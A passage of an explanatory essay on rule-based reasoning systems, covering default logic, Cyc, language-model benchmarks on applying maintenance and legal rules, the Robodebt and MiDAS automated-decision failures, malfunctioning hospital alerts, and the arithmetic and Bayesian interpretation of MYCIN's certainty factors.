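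This makes exceptions much easier to write down, but somebody still has to think of them. If no rule covers a cut-out, or the caretaker never opens the control box, the default applies and the village buys a motor it doesn't need.

Defaults can also conflict. Suppose one default is that a motor that won't run with the power on has failed, and another is that a motor less than a year old has not failed. If a new motor won't run with the power on, applying either default rules out the other. Reiter's logic allows both sets of conclusions, called extensions, without ranking them. The mechanic would have to specify which default takes priority.

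In first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about "all" and "some" things, no procedure can always determine whether a set of statements is consistent. Practical systems therefore restrict what their rules can express or use an incomplete check.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked. He reasoned that people who meet a case outside their specialty fall back on general knowledge, such as that people need water and that the dead don't recover. If a team could state this knowledge once, every later system could use it. Lenat also hoped that the program would eventually have enough knowledge to learn more by reading.

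An early estimate was that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. By 1994 it had about a million rules and other assertions, and by 2017 about 24.5 million, covering roughly 1.5 million terms. Building it had taken well over 1,000 person-years. The team divided the knowledge into contexts, so that "Dracula is a vampire" can be true in one and "vampires don't exist" can be true in another without contradiction. A single general reasoning method proved too slow, so the engineers added more than a thousand specialized ones. Cyc therefore doesn't fit well with Feigenbaum's view that knowledge matters far more than method.

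People disagree about how well Cyc worked. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, points to practical uses, such as a system that helped researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search patient records with questions in English. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in *The Master Algorithm* (2015) that after three decades Cyc was still growing with no end in sight and still couldn't reason with common sense. That year, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus judged that it had influenced AI research less than simpler resources such as Wikipedia. But in 2023 Marcus and Lenat argued that language models could become more trustworthy by borrowing from Cyc.

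Outsiders can't easily settle this because Cycorp released only parts of the knowledge base and published few tests that others could repeat. The number of assertions doesn't help much either, since a knowledge base with 24.5 million assertions may still lack the one needed for the next case.

### Language models and maintenance rules

Language models acquire a lot of general knowledge from text, without anyone writing it as rules. A model's answer to a question about cholera will mention fluids, because almost everything written about treating cholera does. Language models can often answer questions that no knowledge engineer anticipated, so they are much less brittle than MYCIN in this respect. This does not show whether they can also apply rules reliably.

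De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on industrial maintenance in *DiagnosticIQ*. They started with 118 rules that engineers had developed over seven years for 16 types of equipment, including pumps, boilers and chillers. Each rule links sensor conditions to possible causes or repairs. They generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions from these rules. Each question describes the equipment, the conditions that triggered a rule and how long they lasted. The model typically has to pick the most likely cause.

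The best average score on the main test came from Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 73.6% | correct answers, usually from four options, with each equipment type given equal weight |
| More options | 59.8% | the same, with ten options |
| Changed wording | about 48% | ten-option questions answered correctly both in the original form and after changes to the wording, labels and order |
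| Reversed conditions | 20.7% | how often it chose "None of the above" after the researchers reversed the comparisons in the conditions |

In the changed-wording test, the model got roughly 60% of the questions right on each version, but not always the same questions. It would have been right on both versions of a question about 36% of the time if its successes on the two had been unrelated, and about 60% of the time if it had been perfectly consistent. The actual result was halfway between. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better, at 51.5%.

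The questions behind the first three scores give the conditions and leave the model to supply the conclusion. That takes knowledge of machines, so the scores don't directly measure whether a model can follow a rule. The models had plenty of this knowledge. Nine engineering practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of 40 questions, and leading models correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that none of the practitioners got right.

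Reversing the conditions is a better test of logic. It might turn "the valve is more than 97% open" into "less than 97% open", which removes all support for the original diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose that diagnosis 63.4% of the time. None of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" in more than 24.0% of cases. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the models treat a rule more as a template to recognize than as conditions to evaluate. Models might also avoid "None of the above" when a question asks for the most likely cause, which could explain some of the result, but probably not all.

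A correct answer can also come with poor reasoning. In one question, a pump's pressure was far from its target, but its motor ran at a constant speed. Mistral Large chose the right option, that the pressure sensors needed attention, but explained that the constant speed showed the pump was working normally. An expert rated this explanation 2 out of 10. The rule was meant to catch a motor that fails to change speed to correct the pressure.

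The October 2026 revision of *DiagnosticIQ* has no scores for models newer than the Claude Opus 4.6 generation. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested some later models on a different task. Each of its 240 problems, which span six fields, came with a folder of rule documents and a folder of case files that the model could search and analyze by running code. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest overall score, 55.3%. Its score rose only to 60.4% when the researchers supplied the relevant rules, already checked by people, so finding the right rules wasn't its main difficulty.

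Results varied greatly between fields. With the rules supplied, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86.4% on tax but 25.2% on PostgreSQL, a database system. Both fields involved long chains of dependent rules, so chain length alone doesn't explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues used the more advanced GPT-6 Astra to build the problems but didn't test it on them, so *RuleTrek* doesn't show what the strongest models can do.

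Weaknesses of this kind can disappear quickly. Simpson and colleagues, who work at Aethis, a company with its own rule engine, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law. The researchers asked it the seven questions it had missed ten more times each, and it got them wrong every time. By April it was missing only about one of the 68, although its name and version hadn't changed. A company that had tested the model in March would have had no notice of the improvement.

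An inference engine doesn't drift in this way. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 received the complete rule code for a database and 100 possible states of it, half of them legal. The model rejected all 50 legal states, while checks compiled from the same rules classified all 100 states correctly.

Aethis uses language models to draft rules from official texts and a solver to apply them. The solver's answers matched those of the benchmark's formal rules on all 225 of Simpson and colleagues' test cases, as expected, since it was executing those rules. A language model that helped the mechanic draft P4 might well suggest a condition about the thermal cut-out. If it didn't, and the mechanic didn't notice the omission, the solver would recommend a new motor every time the cut-out tripped.

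## Rules that misstate the world or the law

The mechanic's rule about the dead motor was wrong because nobody had thought of the thermal cut-out. Other rules are wrong about things their writers could have checked or already knew. A checker may find no conflict or gap in these rules, and the engine runs them as written. R1 did this when it added parts the factory did not want.

A rule can misstate the world by overgeneralizing. If the village's river runs muddy only in the rainy season, the rule "IF the pump has run for 500 hours, THEN the filter is clogged" will be right only in that season.

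Another is a stand-in measure, something easy to record that takes the place of what matters. Suppose the village wants to know whether the caretaker looks after the pump, and writes "IF the weekly log is missing, THEN the caretaker has neglected the pump." A caretaker who oils the bearings every day but loses the logbook will fail this test. (A stand-in relies on a generalization too, in this case that only neglectful caretakers lose their logs.)

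A rule can also become wrong when its surroundings change. Suppose P1 detects a running motor by the word RUN from the control panel, and the village installs a new panel that sends ON instead. P1 will no longer fire, even though nobody has changed it.

Two government programs, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, show the effects of applying such rules at scale. Both were automated rule systems built to process cases in bulk, unlike the expert systems of the 1980s, which were built to reproduce a specialist's advice. They are still relevant because they mechanically applied explicit if-then rules to facts about people, so their results could be no better than the rules.

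### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for people who had reported too little. It had their annual pay from the tax office, but not the dates on which they had earned it. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), sets out how the system worked, which comes down to two rules:

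- IF a person earned Y dollars in the year, THEN the person earned Y/26 dollars in each fortnight.
- IF that amount is more than the person reported for a fortnight, AND the person has not shown that the report was right, THEN the person must repay part of that fortnight's benefit.

For example, a person might earn 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income.

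| Fortnights | Actual income in each | Averaged income in each | Reported while on benefits | Income allegedly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 with work | $2,000 | $1,000 | not on benefits | none |
| 13 without work | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 each |

The errors cancel out over the whole year, but this person received benefits only in the fortnights without work, when averaging overstates their income. If the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100, an averaged income of 1,000 dollars would reduce it by 450. The system would then calculate 13 overpayments of 450 dollars, or 5,850 dollars in total, for someone who owes nothing. People tend to claim benefits when their income is low, so averaging will usually overstate what they owe.

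The tax figure in this example is accurate, so the entered facts are true. The rule is false, and this was easy to find out. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, social policy researcher Peter Whiteford cites official statistics showing that in 2014 about 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Whiteford also quotes a former student who had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a study benefit for the next six, which is almost exactly the case in the table.

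The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, and recovered about 751 million from some 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a first settlement between the victims and the government. The court also declared such a debt invalid where the benefit depended on fortnightly income and officials relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. Averaging could therefore still be valid for someone on a steady salary. The first rule lacked a condition about steady earnings, much as P2 lacked the one about the valve.

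In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following March didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Officials kept the scheme going after many tribunal decisions had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. They stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke social security law.

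A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme was flawed from the start, failed to calculate income as the law required, often produced inaccurate results, and caused people and their dependants distress and suffering.

By then the government had cancelled the debts, promised to repay what it had collected, and paid about 112 million dollars under the 2021 settlement. Documents released by the inquiry led to a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On June 23, 2026, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million in compensation. Victims can take a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars, depending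 on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. Some bereaved relatives can also claim, because the court accepted that many documented deaths were connected with these debts. About 125,000 people had registered, and the scheme had cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

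### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. Under state law, fraud means that a claimant received too much because of an *intentional* false statement or omission. MiDAS had no way of determining what anyone intended. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes the "logic trees" it used instead. Written as rules, the main branches were:

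- IF an employer paid the claimant during a quarter in which the claimant also received benefits, THEN flag the claim and send a questionnaire.
- IF no answer arrives within 10 days online or 14 days by post, THEN the claimant committed fraud.
- IF the claimant's stated reason for believing they were entitled to benefits is "I needed the money", "Someone else certified (reported) for me" or "Someone else filed my claim for me", THEN the claimant committed fraud.

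The last rule applied even if the claimant had answered "no" when asked whether they had intentionally given false information. Needing money is weak evidence of fraud among people who have lost their jobs.

Failure to answer a questionnaire was also poor evidence of intent. MiDAS reviewed claims up to six years old, so many questionnaires went to people who had stopped receiving benefits long before and had little reason to check their accounts. Those who had chosen to be contacted by email got a message that didn't mention fraud. The system also kept mailing letters to addresses from which earlier letters had been returned. The penalty for fraud was two or four times the overpayment, depending on its size, and the agency could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

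MiDAS also had the same flaw as Robodebt. If an employer hadn't itemized a claimant's pay by week, the system divided the quarter's total equally across 13 weeks. The judge, David Lawson, wrote that there was nothing inherently wrong with averaging when investigating an overpayment, but that a finding of fraud based only on a conflict with averaged earnings was neither fair nor impartial.

Some of the facts were also wrong. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a fault in importing data often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

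The 93% in that title comes from the state's first review, which covered only some of the cases. The full review gave lower figures, which the Michigan Talent Investment Agency published in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency had reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
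| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, that comes to about 70% of 62,784 cases. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud, so the 70% doesn't show how many claimants had received the right amount. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, so the 85% partly reflects a decision not to count silence as proof. It is a good measure of how many findings lacked support, but is less reliable for estimating how many people were innocent.

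The lawsuits had mixed results. In a February 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review findings made automatically. In *Cahoo*, Judge Lawson found strong evidence that the system's built-in procedures fell short of basic due process, but refused to let the claimants sue as one class because the system's faults had affected them in different ways. An appeal court later held two supervisors immune (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, FindLaw). It ruled that no clearly established law had forbidden the questionnaires and notices in the circumstances of the four remaining claimants, and did not decide whether they were unconstitutional.

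Claimants did better in the state courts. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that they could seek damages from the state for due process violations. That October, the state announced that it would settle the case for 20 million US dollars (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

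### Hospital alerts that stopped working

Robodebt's averaging rule was false from the start, but some hospital rules worked well until something around them changed. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that recommended thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can harm the thyroid. When the drug's internal code changed in another of the hospital's systems, nobody updated the alert, which still checked for the old code. Patients already taking amiodarone still had that code in their records, so the number of alerts fell gradually, and the fault lasted for years.

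Adam Wright and colleagues (2016) investigated this case and three others from the same hospital in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. In one of the others, someone had accidentally edited a rule about testing children for lead, and the alert stopped. In another, a software upgrade set off many false alerts. In the last, a fault in an outside drug classification led an alert to suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one.

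To find out how common such faults were, Wright and colleagues also ran a preliminary survey of chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. Officers who had seen one may have been more likely to reply, which would make the 93% too high, but the survey also missed any malfunctions that officers hadn't noticed. It doesn't show what share of alerts were faulty.

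In a 2018 follow-up, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright and colleagues collected 68 cases from 14 health care organizations. The most frequent causes were mistakes in building a rule or in its underlying idea, and new terms or concepts that the rule didn't cover. User reports revealed most of the faults. Such reports are better at revealing false alerts than missing ones, since a physician who gets no reminder about a thyroid test sees nothing to report.

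### Were the rules to blame?

One could reply that people caused these failures. Officials chose the rules, ignored warnings and sent letters to addresses they knew were out of date. There is good evidence for this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people over Robodebt and found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had intentionally misled staff at another department while the Cabinet proposal was in preparation, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared the other four. (The claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or didn't care, never went to trial, because the parties settled.)

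The averaging rule made the debts wrong. The officials' conduct explains how Robodebt got through Cabinet and why it lasted so long, but honest officials who believed in averaging would have sent the person in the example the same demand for 5,850 dollars. Replacing the computer with a person who followed the same rule wouldn't have fixed the error either. In Michigan, staff could decide a case themselves, but they used the same logic trees.

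Automation also removed people whose doubts might have been useful. One of Michigan's contractors had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they considered too harsh on claimants. The contractor treated this reluctance as a fault in the agency's culture, but a knowledge engineer might have asked the staff what they knew about claimants that made them hesitate.

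The objection is right about responsibility, since a rule can't be held responsible for anything. But better conduct alone would not have made the rules true, and someone still had to discover they were false.

### Defences

The easiest safeguard is to test the rules on real cases before using them. For Robodebt, officials could have compared actual fortnightly earnings with the average for a few hundred people whose payslips they already held. In Michigan, even a tiny sample might have revealed the problem. If 85% of the computer's findings would fail a review, the chance that five picked at random would all pass is 0.15⁵, or about 1 in 13,000. This assumes that the reviewers would have applied the standard the state adopted later, rather than only checking that the logic trees had worked as designed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document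 the assumptions behind such programs and test new ones with recipients in mind.

Testing before launch would not have caught the amiodarone alert's failure, because the rule was correct at the time. A hospital has to repeat its tests whenever a connected system changes, and it can also track how often each alert fires. A sudden drop to zero is easy to see on a chart, but the amiodarone alert's slow decline would have been harder to distinguish from a real fall in the number of patients who needed the lab test.

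Human review has a mixed record. Michigan's reviewers reversed 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator, compared with 85% of those that hadn't. Investigators may account for some of the difference, but the agency didn't choose their cases at random, so the figures can't show how much. An error rate of 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Reviewers also depend on what others tell them. An official misled the Ombudsman's office during its investigation of Robodebt, and in April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law.

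Appeals can correct individual cases, but only for people who know they can appeal and do so in time. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the Michigan fraud findings from the MiDAS period, about 7%. In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, for whom the state case is named. It seized Bauserman's tax refund the following June despite a timely protest, then declared its findings void in September and returned the money.

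A successful appeal also leaves the rule in place unless someone changes it. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, but the system kept using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that departments identify significant tribunal decisions and report them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions.

A more ambitious idea is to write the law and the code together, so that lawyers can compare each rule with the text it implements. The team behind Direct File, the American tax service, worked partly in this way. Catala, a programming language designed in France for this purpose, places each piece of code beside the legal passage it comes from. It has a form of default logic built in, because statutes typically give a general rule first and its exceptions later. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe in *Catala*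 how they found an error in the government's own program when they used the language to encode French family benefits.

That is one good result from a project by the language's designers. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) reports much less success among fifteen teams that tried to turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Some teams consisted only of computer scientists, while others included legal experts. Even in the mixed teams, the two sides often misunderstood each other, and most of the resulting tools gave incorrect legal advice and applied overly harsh standards.

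Writing Robodebt this way would probably have exposed the problem early. The law requires a figure for income in a particular fortnight, and a programmer working from its text would have found that the tax office had no such figure. But the department's lawyers had already pointed this out in plain English, and officials went ahead anyway. The Royal Commission also recommended that departments publish the business rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Those experts could then raise objections in public, where officials would find them harder to ignore.

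Some legal conditions shouldn't be turned into code. A program that followed Michigan's fraud law could have calculated the overpayment, but it would have had to pass the case to a person to decide whether the conduct was intentional.

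## Rules with degrees of certainty

Michigan's logic trees had no way to treat an unanswered questionnaire as weak evidence of fraud. With plain if-then rules, a weak sign either counts as proof or is ignored. MYCIN's builders ran into this problem with their first few rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book on the project, says that the specialists, Cohen and Axline, would say that a set of findings "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it.

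DENDRAL had not needed degrees of certainty. Its rules were categorical, and its builders had nested them so that contradictory evidence never came up. The MYCIN group never found a similar arrangement for infections. Several findings could each partly support a different organism, so the program had to keep a running total of the support for each organism.

MYCIN's builders first considered using probabilities and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a 1976 critique of MYCIN's method, Adams explains why this was hard in medicine. The theorem requires figures for how common each disease is and how often each finding accompanies it, and there was rarely enough data to estimate them. Assuming that the findings are independent reduces the number of figures needed, but in most realistic applications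 there are still too many to estimate. The builders settled for asking specialists for one number per rule.

### The arithmetic

That number is the certainty factor, or CF. A CF of 1 means that the evidence proves the conclusion, -1 means that it disproves it, and 0 means that it has no bearing. A CF represents a change in belief, not its level. Under the original definition, a CF of 0.7 means that the evidence closes 70% of the gap between the present probability and certainty, so a probability of 40% would rise to 82%. A CF of -0.5 means that the evidence halves the probability.

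Suppose the mechanic no longer trusts P2 completely and replaces it with three weaker rules:

- C1: IF the flow path is obstructed AND the inlet pressure is low, THEN the inlet filter is clogged (0.7).
- C2: IF the river is muddy, THEN the inlet filter is clogged (0.4).
- C3: IF the caretaker cleaned the filter this week, THEN the inlet filter is clogged (-0.5).

The pressure gauge sometimes sticks, so the caretaker enters "inlet pressure low" with a CF of 0.8. An earlier rule has given "flow path obstructed" a CF of 0.9. The river is certainly muddy, and the caretaker certainly cleaned the filter on Monday. The engine then works as follows:

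1. For conditions joined by AND, it takes the minimum. C1's conditions have CFs of 0.9 and 0.8, which gives 0.8. (For conditions joined by OR, it takes the maximum.)
2. It checks this against a threshold. If the CF isn't above 0.2, the rule fails.
3. Along a chain, it multiplies. C1 supports a clogged filter with 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
4. To combine two positive CFs, x and y, it calculates x + y - xy. C1 and C2 together give 0.56 + 0.4 - 0.224 = 0.736. Two negative CFs combine in the same way, and the result is negative.
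5. To combine a positive CF with a negative one, it adds them and divides by 1 minus the smaller of the two, ignoring signs. With C3, this gives (0.736 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.472.

The result is above 0.2, so P3 can fire and produce the advice to clean the filter. The order in which the engine combines the rules doesn't affect the result. If it combines C2 with C3 first and then adds C1, it still gets 0.472.

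The builders added the threshold to keep the program from pursuing very weak leads and asking the physician questions that could hardly affect the result. A chain of three rules with CFs of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 can't give more than 0.196, even if its starting fact is certain. But the threshold also means that a difference as small as that between 0.19 and 0.21 can decide whether a rule fires.

### Totals that go wrong

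MYCIN first used a simpler formula for conflicting evidence, which combined the support and the opposition separately and then subtracted the opposition from the support. With eight or nine rules of between 0.4 and 0.8 in favor of a conclusion, the support came to about 0.999. A single opposing rule of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just below the threshold, so MYCIN dropped the conclusion even though nearly all the evidence supported it. This occasionally led to wrong inferences.

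Around 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the group, replaced the subtraction with the formula in step 5. With this formula, the same evidence gives 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995. Evidence for and against still almost cancels when the two are nearly equal. For example, 0.55 and -0.5 combine to give 0.1.

The formula for evidence on the same side stayed as it was, and it can give odd results too:

| Rules that fire | Calculation | Combined CF |
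|---|---|---|
| Ten rules of 0.1 | 1 - 0.9¹⁰ | 0.65 |
| One rule of 0.6, entered twice by mistake | 1 - 0.4² | 0.84 |
| Three rules of 0.4 | 1 - 0.6³ | 0.784 |
| One rule of 0.4 with the same three conditions joined by OR | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |

Together, the ten weak rules easily pass the threshold that none of them could pass alone. Victor Yu, who wrote MYCIN's meningitis rules, relied on this when he used CFs as small as 0.05. He expected them to accumulate, as small clues do for a clinician. In 1976 William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected, asking how evidence too weak to yield an acceptable conclusion could be definite enough to grade as 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15.

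The duplicate rule is plainly a mistake, but the last two rows of the table are harder to judge. Suppose the mechanic believes that a filter is probably clogged if the river is muddy, or there has been a storm, or the river is high. MYCIN's rule format didn't allow a rule with OR as its main connective, so the mechanic would write three rules. After a storm, all three would fire. If the mechanic meant them as three signs of the same thing, 0.784 is far too high. The builders knew about this problem from the mid-1970s and could easily have fixed it, but they never saw a clear need.

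### What the number means

Whether 0.784 is too high depends on what a CF measures, and the original definition gives no consistent answer. Heckerman (1985) shows in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* that under that definition, the order of the evidence changes the result. If the probability starts at 40%, evidence with a CF of 0.7 raises it to 82%, and evidence with a CF of -0.5 then halves it to 41%. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. MYCIN's builders wanted order not to matter, and their combining formula gives the same result in either order, so it can't be calculating what the definition describes.

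Heckerman looked for a definition that would fit the formula. It uses the likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem is very simple in this form. If we express probabilities as odds, so that 10% is odds of 1 to 9, then

odds after the evidence = L × odds before the evidence.

The CF that fits MYCIN's formula is:

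- CF = 1 - 1/L, when L is at least 1
- CF = L - 1, when L is less than 1

Evidence has a certainty factor (CF) of 0.8 if it is five times as likely when the conclusion is true as when it is false, and a CF of -0.8 if it is one-fifth as likely.

Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratios for two independent pieces of evidence. If both support the conclusion, with CFs of x and y, their ratios are 1/(1 - x) and 1/(1 - y), so the product is 1/[(1 - x)(1 - y)]. Converting this back into a CF gives 1 - (1 - x)(1 - y), which equals x + y - xy, the formula in step 4.

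Now let y be negative, so that its ratio is 1 + y. The product is (1 + y)/(1 - x). If x is stronger, the product is at least 1, and the combined CF is 1 - (1 - x)/(1 + y), or (x + y)/(1 + y). Since y is negative, 1 + y equals 1 minus the size of y, which gives the formula in step 5. For example, a CF of 0.999 is a ratio of 1,000. An objection of 0.8 divides that by 5, and the resulting ratio of 200 is a CF of 0.995. The same method works when the objection is stronger. Van Melle changed the formula to stop MYCIN from making mistakes and to save computation, and the result was exactly what Bayes' theorem requires for independent evidence.

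This reading also makes the ten weak rules look less strange. A CF of 0.65 is a ratio of about 2.9, which would raise a 10% probability to only about 24%, so reading it as "65% likely" would be a mistake.

Adams had already shown that ranking conclusions by CF, as originally defined, can put them in the wrong order. If evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%, their CFs are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less likely hypothesis ranks higher. MYCIN mostly avoided the problem because it drew up a list of leading organisms and chose drugs to cover them, so it didn't have to name a single best diagnosis.

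The specialists who supplied the numbers probably didn't think of them as changes in belief. Interviewers asked them questions like "Given E, how strongly do you believe in H?", which is about the level of belief. Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that MYCIN therefore collected levels of belief and combined them as if they were changes. If 80% of the village's breakdowns come from a clogged filter whatever the weather, a mechanic asked how strongly to believe in a clog on a sunny day might well answer 0.8. The correct CF is 0, because sunshine doesn't change how likely a clog is.

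Some CFs also took into account the harm a mistake could do. A rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. That may be good medical practice, but it means no single definition fits all of MYCIN's CFs.

### Evidence that repeats itself

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Suppose 10% of breakdowns come from a clogged filter, and a low reading on the inlet gauge is five times as likely when the filter is clogged. A low reading then raises the odds of a clog from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. A second, independent finding with the same ratio raises them to 25:9, or about 74%. But if the second finding is a low reading on a pump-house dial wired to the same sensor as the gauge, the probability stays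 at about 36%. Two rules with certainty factors of 0.8 combine to 0.96 whether or not their evidence is independent.

Heckerman's encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives an example from the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died would together be strong evidence if their sources were independent, but much weaker evidence if all three came from the same telephone interview. The CF formula gives the same result in both cases.

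Independence also limits which numbers an expert can choose, as Adams pointed out. If 1 patient in 11 has a disease, a finding with a CF of 0.7 under the original definition raises the probability of the disease from 1/11 to 8/11, eight times what it was. If a second finding also had a CF of 0.7, and the two were independent both among patients with the disease and among patients in general, it would multiply the probability by eight again, to 64/11, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. With the first CF at 0.7, the second can't be more than about 0.04 if the findings are independent in both groups, and an expert who writes rules one at a time would have no reason to suspect this limit.

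### Rules that only look separate

Davis and King praised rule-based systems because people can add or remove a rule without rewriting the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) distinguish two kinds of this modularity in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*. Syntactic modularity means that the program still runs after the change, while semantic modularity means that the other rules are still as true as they were. A rule such as "if two lines are parallel, they don't intersect" is modular in both senses, since nothing else in the rule base can affect its truth. Rules with certainty factors between -1 and 1 are syntactically modular but rarely semantically modular.

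Their *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987) illustrates this with three jars of jelly beans. Jar A holds one white bean and one black, jar B two white, and jar C two black. Somebody picks a jar at random and, without looking inside, draws one bean at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. We want the CF for the rule "IF the bean is black, THEN it is jar A".

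No single CF is right for both draws. On the first draw, the chance of a black bean is 1/2 if the jar is A and also 1/2 if it is B or C, so L is 1 and the CF is 0. But if the first bean was white, the jar can't be C. Jar B has no black beans, so a black bean on the second draw proves that the jar is A, and the CF is 1.

The draws are independent for any given jar. But "not jar A" means either B or C, and the first draw changes their relative probabilities. This almost always happens when there are three or more competing answers. MYCIN's main question, the identity of an organism, had many more than three possible answers.

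Another difficulty comes from effects with more than one cause. In a story that Heckerman and Horvitz borrow from Kim and Pearl, a Mr. Holmes hears by telephone that his burglar alarm is ringing, and then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. Heckerman tells it with two neighbors, the joker Watson and the more reliable Mrs. Gibbons, and writes it as five rules:

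- IF Watson calls, THEN the alarm rang (0.5).
- IF Gibbons calls, THEN the alarm rang (0.9).
- IF the alarm rang, THEN there was a burglary (0.99).
- IF the radio reports an earthquake, THEN there was one (0.9998).
- IF there was an earthquake, THEN the alarm rang (0.95).

After both calls, the CF for "alarm" is 0.95 and the CF for "burglary" is 0.94. The radio report of the earthquake then adds support for "alarm", and the engine passes that support on to "burglary", raising its CF to 0.99. But the report should make Holmes less worried about a burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm. The village pump example has the same structure. Bubbles in the inlet pipe suggest a lost prime, which explains the lack of water and makes a clogged filter less likely.

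A rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a CF of -0.7, would apply even when nobody had called about an alarm. A radio report of an earthquake would then lower Holmes's belief in a burglary, although without an alarm call the report has no bearing on the matter. Rules can represent the situation correctly only if somebody writes one for almost every combination of observations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of clues.

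Clancey had found the same thing in 1976, in a memo about when to carry an umbrella. Its three rules gave "rain today" a CF of 0.1 if the forecast was a 20% chance of rain, -0.9 if it was summer, and 0.1 if there were many clouds. Each rule seemed reasonable on its own. When all three fired, MYCIN's formula at the time gave -0.71, but Clancey's judgment was 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are stronger evidence in summer, when both are rare. (The revised formula gives -0.88, which is even further off.) Clancey concluded that rules should be written for combinations of the conditions.

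### Why MYCIN did well anyway

The MYCIN team accepted much of this criticism. In January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared, Shortliffe wrote an internal memo that made several of the same points and outlined five other models. His preferred model would have required the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence was considered. The team never built it, partly for lack of time, but mainly because MYCIN's decisions were already excellent. Some members also preferred to ask experts for only one number per rule, rather than use a sounder method that required two or more.

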